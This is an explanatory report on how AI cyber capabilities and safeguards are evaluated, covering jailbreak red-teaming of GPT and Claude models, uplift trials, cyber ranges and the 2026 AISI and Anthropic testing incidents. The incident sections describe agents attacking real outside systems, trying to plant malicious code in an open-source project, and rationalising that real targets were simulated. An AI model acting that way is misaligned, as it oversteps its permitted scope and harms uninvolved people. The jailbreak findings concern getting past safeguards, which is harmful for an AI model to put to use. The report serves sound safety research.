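- **After safeguards**, the result describes what a user can obtain. The drop from the earlier result shows how much the safeguards achieve, provided that the tasks, tools and budget stay the same.
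- **Close to release**, a further test shows whether late training has changed the model, or an adjustment to a filter has opened a gap.

Outside testers may not get to check a model's final safeguards before release. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem, which OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't include a second attempt by AISI.

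OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders a less restricted version of the company's models. OpenAI's figures for it show how much safeguards can change a result. The table gives the share of requests each model completed.

| Type of request | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorized attack testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

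Astra is far better than Sol at developing exploits, but it completed fewer of these requests in the default configuration. Someone comparing only the public products might conclude that OpenAI's models were getting slightly worse at this work. Daybreak Blue access still leaves some safeguards in place. In a separate OpenAI test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra with this access fully completed only 3.5%.

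The default figures describe what happens when people simply ask. Finding out what a determined person could obtain requires red-teaming with the safeguards on.

Anthropic's releases allow a similar comparison. Like their 5.2 successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's announcement. When Fable 5's filters detect cyber work, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. In Anthropic's evaluations, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests of skills such as exploit development. A cyber score for Fable 5 is largely a score for Opus 4.8. Early data reported by SecurityWeek indicated that at least 95% of sessions never triggered the switch.

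Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with and without attempts to evade its safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. Automated red-teaming succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex, realistic ones. Attackers are likely to keep trying after a refusal, so the perfect score without evasion attempts doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist them.

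### What outside testers found

Outside testers have reached very different conclusions about recent models. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including those that required the model to work over many turns.

AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then repaired the safeguards. AISI could see the exact wording of the safety policies, the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback from the filters. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact.

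Four private firms also tested GPT-5.6, with similar access, for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI says that it mitigated all their findings before launch and worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. Fixing a known jailbreak removes one way past the safeguards but doesn't show how many others remain.

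The results for Claude Fable 5 looked much better. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether testers had found partial ones. A partial jailbreak could still help an attacker if it worked on the one step they were stuck on.

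For GPT-6 Astra, four private firms again had more access than ordinary users, including feedback on which layer had blocked a request. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to obtain help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then assessed how much it weakened the model. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development, and the company added mitigations.

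These results are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies' models, or even OpenAI's successive models. AISI's testers had inside information about GPT-5.6's safeguards that real attackers would lack, so the hours they needed probably understate how long an outsider would take. But a popular model may face thousands of people trying to break its safeguards for months. The criteria also changed between the two OpenAI releases. For GPT-5.6, the private firms looked for universal jailbreaks that worked on several examples, and OpenAI then tried these on longer benchmarks. For Astra, the card describes assessing severity by policy coverage and lost ability.

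### What "nothing found" is worth

A search that finds no jailbreaks still puts a rough limit on how easy they are to find. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). For 1,000 hours, this chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.003, or one discovery about every 330 hours. Finding none in 1,000 hours is therefore good evidence against a higher rate, but outsiders who spent 10,000 hours could still find about thirty.

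Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes that every hour of testing is equally useful. A specialist who spends 300 hours on one system may find something that 300 beginners would miss in an hour each. Testers' skill also changes over time. OpenAI values its long relationships with red-teaming firms because their people get to know its safeguards and improve their methods from one launch to the next. This makes each test more demanding, but a change in the results may then come from the testers as well as from the model.

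The effort needed to jailbreak a model is often a better measure of its safeguards than whether it can be jailbroken at all. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A yes-or-no measure would give the same result for both. The comparison covers certain kinds of malicious request, which may not include cyber ones, but it suggests that safeguards can improve a great deal while remaining breakable.

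OpenAI uses a related measure in some of its automated tests. An attacking model gets a fixed number of attempts, and the defence succeeds only if all of them fail. A model that independently resisted 99% of attempts would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. The test is appropriately strict, but it covers only the model. In actual use, filters and account bans might stop an attacker long before the hundredth attempt.

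Fixed tests are easier to repeat than red-teaming, but they can also be biased. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak prompts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%, again without the additional production safeguards. Other AI models generated these prompts to get past GPT models, and OpenAI warns that the set was designed to jailbreak earlier versions. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from facing attacks aimed at its predecessors. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so familiarity with an attacker from training can't fully explain Astra's score.

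Outsiders can rarely repeat a red-team exercise. Once a developer fixes a weakness, the same attack should no longer work, and publishing the details before then would help real attackers. Readers therefore usually have to rely on a short summary in the developer's system card. In September OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. This could make their severity easier to compare, but testers would still differ in skill, time and access.

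A low success rate for attacks is also weak evidence of good safeguards unless the model remains useful. A system that refused every question about security would be almost impossible to jailbreak but useless to defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder more legitimate work at launch than it wanted them to in the long run. Refusals can also affect human uplift trials by reducing how much help participants receive.

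### Models with downloadable weights

The difference between what a model can do and what the public can get from it depends on the developer's control over access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why developers of open-weight models largely lack this control. Monitoring, filters and bans work only while people use a model through a supervised service. Refusal training stays in the weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

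AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but AISI could still test it. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI later released the weights, so other people could run the model on their own equipment.

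Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testing it before safeguards are added is the best guide to what the public can obtain. Red-teaming can still reveal unexpected abilities, but a jailbreak found after release is much less informative. Releasing an improved version doesn't replace the copies people already have, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for all its users at once.

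The Frontier Model Forum lists training methods intended to keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities, or to remove selected ones afterwards. This kind of protection might survive the release of the model's weights. If such a method worked, the model would score lower on ordinary capability tests, but evaluators would also have to check whether further training could restore the ability. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models it tested, and thinks its results probably underestimate their maximum ability slightly.

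## What do human uplift trials measure?

Human uplift trials measure how much AI helps people by comparing how people with and without it perform on the same task. If 50% of the people with AI complete an attack and 32% of those without it do, the uplift is 18 percentage points. The uplift can also be negative, because bad advice wastes time. Red-teaming can show that a model will give harmful help to someone who asks in the right way, but not how much difference the help makes, since that person might have succeeded without it or might fail even with it.

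*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions of "uplift". AISI's definition concerns harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one version of a model to the next. A developer may therefore report "uplift" from a test with no human participants.

### How a trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, because people who already use AI may be more skilled or more curious than those who don't. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation evenly on average, so any remaining difference between the groups comes from the AI or from chance.

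In a small trial, random assignment can still put most of the best participants in one group. Researchers can reduce this risk by sorting people into skill tiers and randomly assigning them within each tier. They can also use the tiers to report novices' results separately, which is useful because several developers' thresholds concern people with little skill.

The control group, which works without AI, needs some other source of help, such as internet search. Comparing AI users with people who have no help at all would exaggerate what AI adds to the help already available. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that the help given to control groups varied widely. Some studies allow only basic search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. Two trials of the same model could therefore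 correctly report different amounts of uplift.

As on a cyber range, researchers can record either whether each person completes the whole attack or how many steps they complete.

Speed matters to an attacker with many targets, but completion times exist only for participants who finish the task. Suppose AI makes everyone faster and also helps several weak participants finish when they would otherwise have failed. Their slow times could raise the AI group's average, making it look as though AI slowed people down.

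### Meta's 2024 study

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which accompanied Meta's release of Llama 3, reports an early cyber uplift study of 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security and half had technical jobs outside security. Each participant spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using Llama 3 405B as a chatbot.

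With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and saved about nine minutes per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither group's change in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either one-hour session.

Comparing each person's work with and without AI controls for differences between individuals, but everyone in this study worked without AI first. Anything they learned in the first hour could help them in the second and look like uplift. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, along with problems that could have hidden uplift. The second hour sometimes overlapped with participants' meetings, and some people let the model finish long answers so that observers would have the complete output. Randomizing the order of the two conditions would have balanced the effect of learning between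 them.

### RAND's trial for AISI

AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to run a larger, randomized trial focused on people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

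The trial used three attack chains, with challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, according to RAND's follow-up report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Participants were either novices or "technical" users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

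Most estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This seems plausible, but the pattern could also partly reflect how many novices reached the later questions. If fewer did, the trial had less chance to detect any help there.

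Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they compare only people who finished. AI may have changed who finished as well as how fast they worked.

The trial measured uplift with the models' safeguards in place, and these also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

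### What "not significant" means

A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. In a small trial, chance can easily produce large differences, so even a substantial gain may not be significant.

RAND's summary doesn't divide the 157 participants by skill tier and group, so the sizes in this example are assumed. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that about half of them completed the easiest chain. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is then:

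1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points

A measured gain of 18 points would be compatible with a true effect between a 4-point loss and a 40-point gain. This range includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant, but it also includes gains large enough to worry developers. The margin of error, 22 points here, would be narrower if the success rates were further from 50%. For example, it would be about 17 points with rates of 28% and 10%.

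A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 40 people per group, a trial would detect a true 18-percentage-point gain a little more than a third of the time, so most such trials would report no significant uplift even though the AI helped. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for 80% power when success rates are near 50%.

| True gain | Usual standard (5%) | Stricter standard (0.5%) |
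|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,660 |
| 10 points | 390 | 660 |
| 18 points | 120 | 200 |
| 30 points | 40 | 70 |
| 50 points | 12 | 20 |

Comparing uplift between tiers is even harder. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but with the same assumed group sizes, the margin of error is about 31 points. RAND is right to call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

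The stricter standard in the table comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends it for new claims about AI's effects because early false positives could mislead a young field. However, for a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, missing a real gain may be worse than reacting to a false one. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that researchers report the size of an effect and its range of uncertainty, not just whether it was statistically significant.

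To show that uplift is too small to matter, researchers need to decide in advance what gain would matter, then show that the whole range of plausible gains lies below it. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. If a developer considered a 10-point gain dangerous, a range from −4 to 40 points would not settle whether the uplift was dangerous.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than pursue statistical power or formal tests, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is less convincing for capability thresholds, since a developer has to decide whether a model has crossed one. But description can still explain a result. RAND learned that novices gained most at the start only because it recorded progress through each chain.

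### Tasks that almost nobody completes

On RAND's harder chains, both groups scored so low that their scores could hardly differ, which is called a floor effect. The result still tells us something about complete attacks, because if none of 40 people with AI finishes a task, the true completion rate is unlikely to be above about 7%. Evidently, few of these participants could complete a difficult attack in eight hours with the models RAND tested.

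A floor effect, where nearly everyone fails even with AI, hides smaller benefits. Someone who gets through nine-tenths of an attack with AI and someone who gives up at the start without it both count as failures. The difference between them would matter if the first person had more time, a better model or a friend who could do the last step. A ceiling effect arises when nearly everyone succeeds without AI. Researchers can look for both effects by trying the tasks on a few people before the trial, as the guidelines recommend.

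In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues kept scores from clustering near zero by choosing tasks within novices' reach and counting the steps they completed. A "script kiddie" is an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's programs. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some worked with code written by mid-2025 models, while others had only the internet.

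Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which combined separate results from the eight tasks, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. The 95% range was 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, or no difference, so this result wasn't significant. The two analyses point in the same direction, and Che and colleagues attribute the weaker result to having only eight tasks.

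Weaker performers also closed 47% of the gap to the best, though part of this may be regression to the mean. Some people do badly in one round through bad luck and do better in the next whatever help they get, so those who score low in one round will usually improve.

### A large gain among penetration testers

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much clearer gain. The researchers matched 40 penetration testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. They randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself, with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model. Each had eight hours to test an identical simulated network, most of which was not directly reachable from outside.

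Experts checked every reported finding and gave each valid one between 1 and 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

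The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 trials. The trial had a quarter as many participants as RAND's, but the effect was large enough to detect. The share of people who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a margin of error of roughly 26 points.

AI didn't help with everything. A participant without AI had the highest individual score, 158, while the best AI user scored 135. People without AI also found 16 flaws that no AI user found, 11 of them rated high or critical. The AI users tended to follow similar paths, and 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network got in through the same application.

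In its one run alone, the agent scored higher than the average person using it but never reached the internal network. A single run is weak evidence of what the agent could do alone, but the recordings suggest how people helped. In one session, the agent reported that it had run out of ways to take control of a machine. The participant told it to search more widely, and it then broke through to the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

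This trial may have found so much more uplift than RAND's because its participants were more experienced, the model was newer and the agent could act on the network itself. All 40 participants also got a foothold in the outer part of the network, so there was no floor effect. The two trials don't show which difference mattered most, and this one provides little evidence about novices.

The gain over normal professional practice may also be smaller. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95% had used language models for that work in the previous year, whereas the control group worked without them. The trial covered only one network and one combination of agent and model.

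### People and AI in a live competition

A study without a control group can't measure uplift, but it can show how people use AI and where they go wrong. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 agreed to use an AI assistant that offered three of Anthropic's Claude models and recorded their conversations. The 17 challenges were new, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training.

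Before the competition, most participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. They rejected less than 1% of the commands and code it suggested, and typically reported the output within half a minute. A challenge author who reviewed some of the conversations thought such users were merely passing messages between the AI and the computer.

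Skill with AI seemed to matter a great deal. People who reported more experience using AI for security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little experience. Conversations with AI novices accounted for 91% of the refusals. This suggests that safeguards could reduce uplift most for beginners, although the study didn't assign experience at random, so experienced users may differ in other ways.

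The researchers also gave the challenges to 12 autonomous set-ups, each pairing one of four agents with one of the same three models. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second in the competition. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Participants had access to the same model, so they evidently got less from it than it could deliver. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context often held people back more than the model did.

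The comparison slightly favours the agents, because each had up to three attempts per challenge and the one that placed second was the best of 12 set-ups, the weakest of which scored only 300 points. Still, a chatbot trial with inexperienced users could show little uplift from a model that would perform well in an agent.

The best agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and, by giving it occasional guidance, solved two more. This raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the competition. The developers knew their system and which challenges it had failed, so the result is better evidence of what a skilled user can add than of what most people would.

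### Changing models and imperfect control groups

Trials take months to recruit for, run and analyse, and models improve in the meantime. RAND published its results in May 2026, but it had tested models from August 2025 or earlier. A month after publication, Sperisen and colleagues reported that newer AI agents could solve each of the trial's challenges in under an hour. Repeating a trial on a newer model also requires participants who haven't seen the tasks.

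A model can also change during a trial. One researcher working on a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests while keeping the same name. If only the early participants used the more helpful version, the trial's average result would not be accurate for either version. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version.

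People in the control group may secretly use AI, which is much easier to obtain than an experimental drug. If a fifth of them did so and benefited as much as the AI group, a true gain of 18 points would appear as about 14. Excluding these participants can introduce a new bias, since they may have been struggling the most. The guidelines therefore recommend that the main analysis compare everyone by assigned group. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, or let them admit to using AI after the trial without penalty.

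Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. RAND's "onboarding" uplift, for example, may have come partly from motivation. Someone measuring a model's technical contribution would want to exclude this effect, but it matters for assessing risk, because a beginner who keeps going with an AI's encouragement is more dangerous than one who gives up.

### Volunteers and attackers

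Researchers can't recruit real criminals for a trial, so they use students, professionals and other volunteers. Real attackers may be more motivated than these volunteers, work together, or spend weeks on one target. They may also be less skilled. These differences could make a trial's estimate of uplift too high or too low.

A trial also measures the average gain, whereas the danger may come from a few unusual people. Suppose AI enabled one novice in a hundred to carry out a serious attack. About two times in three, a group of 40 novices would include no such person, and the trial would probably show no uplift. A million novices with access to the model would include about 10,000 of them.

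Eight hours is also a short time to learn to use AI well. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little at first but succeed after six months of learning. Another distinguished between how much people gain from a model now and how much they would gain after several years of practice. A trial measures the immediate gain, but the decision to release a model, especially one with downloadable weights, also depends on the later gain.

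The choice of task can have a similarly large effect on the result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarizes two biology studies that illustrate this. In one, AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. The other, a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found no significant gain on its main outcome. The gap between test and reality may be smaller for cyberattacks, since they happen on computers. But a cyber trial still covers only a few of the ways to attack a network, so finding no uplift on those doesn't rule it out on others.

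### Why researchers still run them

Despite these problems, trials are the only direct measure of what people gain from AI. Every other method requires an assumption about how a model's own performance translates into help for its users, and that assumption can be wrong in either direction. At the university competition, the best agent did far better than most of the people who had access to the same model, so a test of the model alone would have overestimated what most users could achieve. On the simulated network in Yu and colleagues' trial, the agent never reached the internal machines by itself, but 13 of the 20 people using it did, so testing the agent alone would have underestimated what most users could achieve.

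Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report the uplift their models could provide. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they also recommend that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks. Several of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared sets of tasks, which would reduce the cost of each trial and make results easier to compare. Researchers would still have to recruit new people for every new model.

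## How close to a real attack can a test safely come?

In almost every published test, no one defends the network against the attacker, whether that is a volunteer with a chatbot or a model working alone. Tests differ from real attacks in other ways, and these differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but this brings risks. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took action against real people and organizations.

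### What most tests leave out

The biggest omission from these tests is a defender who responds. A security team can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password, which may stop an attack that works on an undefended network. Tests without such a team therefore overstate a model's chances against a well-run organization, and they don't measure how much speed matters. If the team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, a 15-hour attack would succeed about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵) and a five-hour attack about 59% of the time, even if both always succeeded on an undefended network.

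Most tests also have no penalty for being detected, which inflates scores that count a success in any of several attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten about 97% of the time. If each failure had a 50% chance of alerting the defender and ending the attack, that figure would fall to about 46%. These tests don't measure stealth either, because a model that sets off every alarm may be unable to avoid detection, or may be able to but not do so because the test doesn't reward it.

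Few tests use production systems, the ones that organizations rely on every day, so results can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. A practice network with a deliberately planted attack route is easier to break into than some real networks, but it also lacks the real users and forgotten machines that provide some of the easiest ways in.

Testers also make the task easier by telling the model what to retrieve, whereas a real intruder has to work out what is worth taking and when to stop. However, the model must attack the target the testers choose, while a criminal who only wants money can give up on a well-protected company and try another. A model that could break into only 2% of companies would probably fail a test on any one of them, but an attacker who used it against a thousand would get into about twenty.

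Another bias comes from testing attack alone, which, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, leaves out the help AI may be giving defenders. A model's rising scores could therefore overstate the change in risk, since the networks it would face may also be getting better defended.

### Adding defenders

AISI has wanted defences in its tests since at least 2025. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that capture-the-flag tasks represent defensive monitoring poorly, and described ranges with defensive tools, several operating systems and realistic network layouts. In April 2026, after testing Claude Mythos Preview on undefended ranges, AISI said it would work on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for signs of an intruder) and real-time incident response.

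It has carried out part of this plan, since Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody watching the network. A team that investigates an alarm and decides how to respond is much harder to provide.

RAND's researchers made a similar recommendation in June, after newer agents quickly solved the challenges from their human trial. Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests are far more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

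That dependence is a serious problem for measurement. A model that beats a tired team of two might lose to a good team of ten, so the score reflects the defenders as well as the model. The defenders also learn from each run, so a fair comparison of two models needs either fresh defenders or a careful order of testing, much like a human uplift trial. Staffing the defence would also cost far more than running the model, since ten 15-hour runs with two analysts on duty would take 300 hours of specialist work.

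Tests against automatic defences are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they have a similar, milder problem. Commercial detection products act on their own and may behave differently from one day to the next. If an attack succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the testers have to find out whether the model or the product changed.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular has worked on another omission, the lack of real systems. Its *FrontierCyber* has models attack physical phones, databases, networks and current software, with many of their normal protections in place. It does not tell the models where to look. Irregular hosts the systems itself, so a successful attack harms no one.

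To keep such an open task comparable between models, Irregular fixes three things:

- The environment is the system under attack, including its exact version and settings.
- The objective is a specific result, such as reading a protected file. A hidden string or similar marker proves that the model achieved it.
- The configuration covers the model's starting access, tools, information and budget.

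Because these challenges have no planted flaw, Irregular can't know in advance how hard one is, or whether it has a solution. It predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system and how closely security specialists have already examined it. It sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite, and revises its estimates after seeing how models perform. This is slightly circular, because the models' results help set the difficulty ratings used to assess them. Irregular responds by judging a model on the whole suite, never on a single challenge.

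It also records partial progress. In one type of phone challenge, for example, testers install an app with a distinctive name. A model confined to the browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone, so if that name appears in its reasoning, it has probably got past a barrier. A test that checked only the final objective would count the same run as a failure.

The main drawback of using current systems is that the test changes over time. When a model finds a new flaw, Irregular reports it to the system's maker, who can then fix it, and the flaw eventually becomes public. The challenge may then test a model's ability to use known information, or that solution may no longer work. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same dated version of the suite and at the same time. It warns that runs in June and September wouldn't be comparable even on the same version, because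 the flaws may have become easier to find. So FrontierCyber is better for ranking models in a given month than for tracking progress over several years.

Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that older benchmarks are becoming less useful and that its own is needed. When it first described FrontierCyber, it reported new vulnerabilities and clear improvement between generations of models, but gave no scores. The later results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol support this argument better because they show that the suite can distinguish between two strong models, both of which scored well below the maximum.

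FrontierCyber still has no defenders who respond. Irregular mentions "detection pressure", in which the model must reach its objective without triggering specified alerts, but only as a possible extension. Even the comparison of professionals and AI agents on a live university network didn't fully test how attackers fare against active defenders, because the IT staff held back. Evaluators who use a live network have good reason to ask its defenders to hold back, but this makes the defence less realistic.

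### The incident at AISI

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to work on its own over many steps to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full ability. Both choices were common in evaluations of this kind. The machines were isolated from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of that isolation. The agents reached the outside world through the connection AISI had opened for them.

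On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering what had happened. Its review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all from 25 to 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding and human vigilance had stopped them.

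Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were involved, compared with one of 35 Sol runs (3%). The gap probably reflects a real difference, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Open internet access therefore also weakened the test as a measurement, since measuring a success rate normally requires every run to start afresh.

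AISI gave several causes. The agents were persistent, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable within the agent's limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, though some agents did so even when they had everything they needed. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

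AISI stopped all related evaluations, cut off internal access to the most capable models and contacted the people and organizations affected. It published its account on 4 August and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth. The same partner company built the tests in all four cases.

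The tests were capture-the-flag challenges. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The incidents involved four models and seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

AISI needed to reconsider its policy because it had opened the connection on purpose, whereas Anthropic's tests had one by accident, so Anthropic needed to check that the tests it believed were isolated actually were.

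The incidents were difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. That incident dated from January, and Anthropic identified it only in August, while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected and gave METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation. It also isolated its test environments more strictly, added monitoring and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

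In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly stated that the internet they had reached was simulated. It changed this assessment after rerunning parts of the tests. Mythos 5 continued even when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

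AISI's researchers came to a similar view of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other developers.

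The more realistic a simulation is, the harder it is for a model to tell it from the real world, and some models resist the evidence even when they have it. So evaluators can't count on a model to notice that it has left the test. Newer models may not solve the problem. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But in Anthropic's reconstruction of a task whose only solution lay out of bounds, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

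### AISI's pause and new precautions

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most testing. It had made the three changes it promised in August.

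AISI used to allow internet access as standard in cyber tests, but staff must now justify it in each case. AISI planned to build detailed network controls into its ranges so that a model could have only the connections a test requires.

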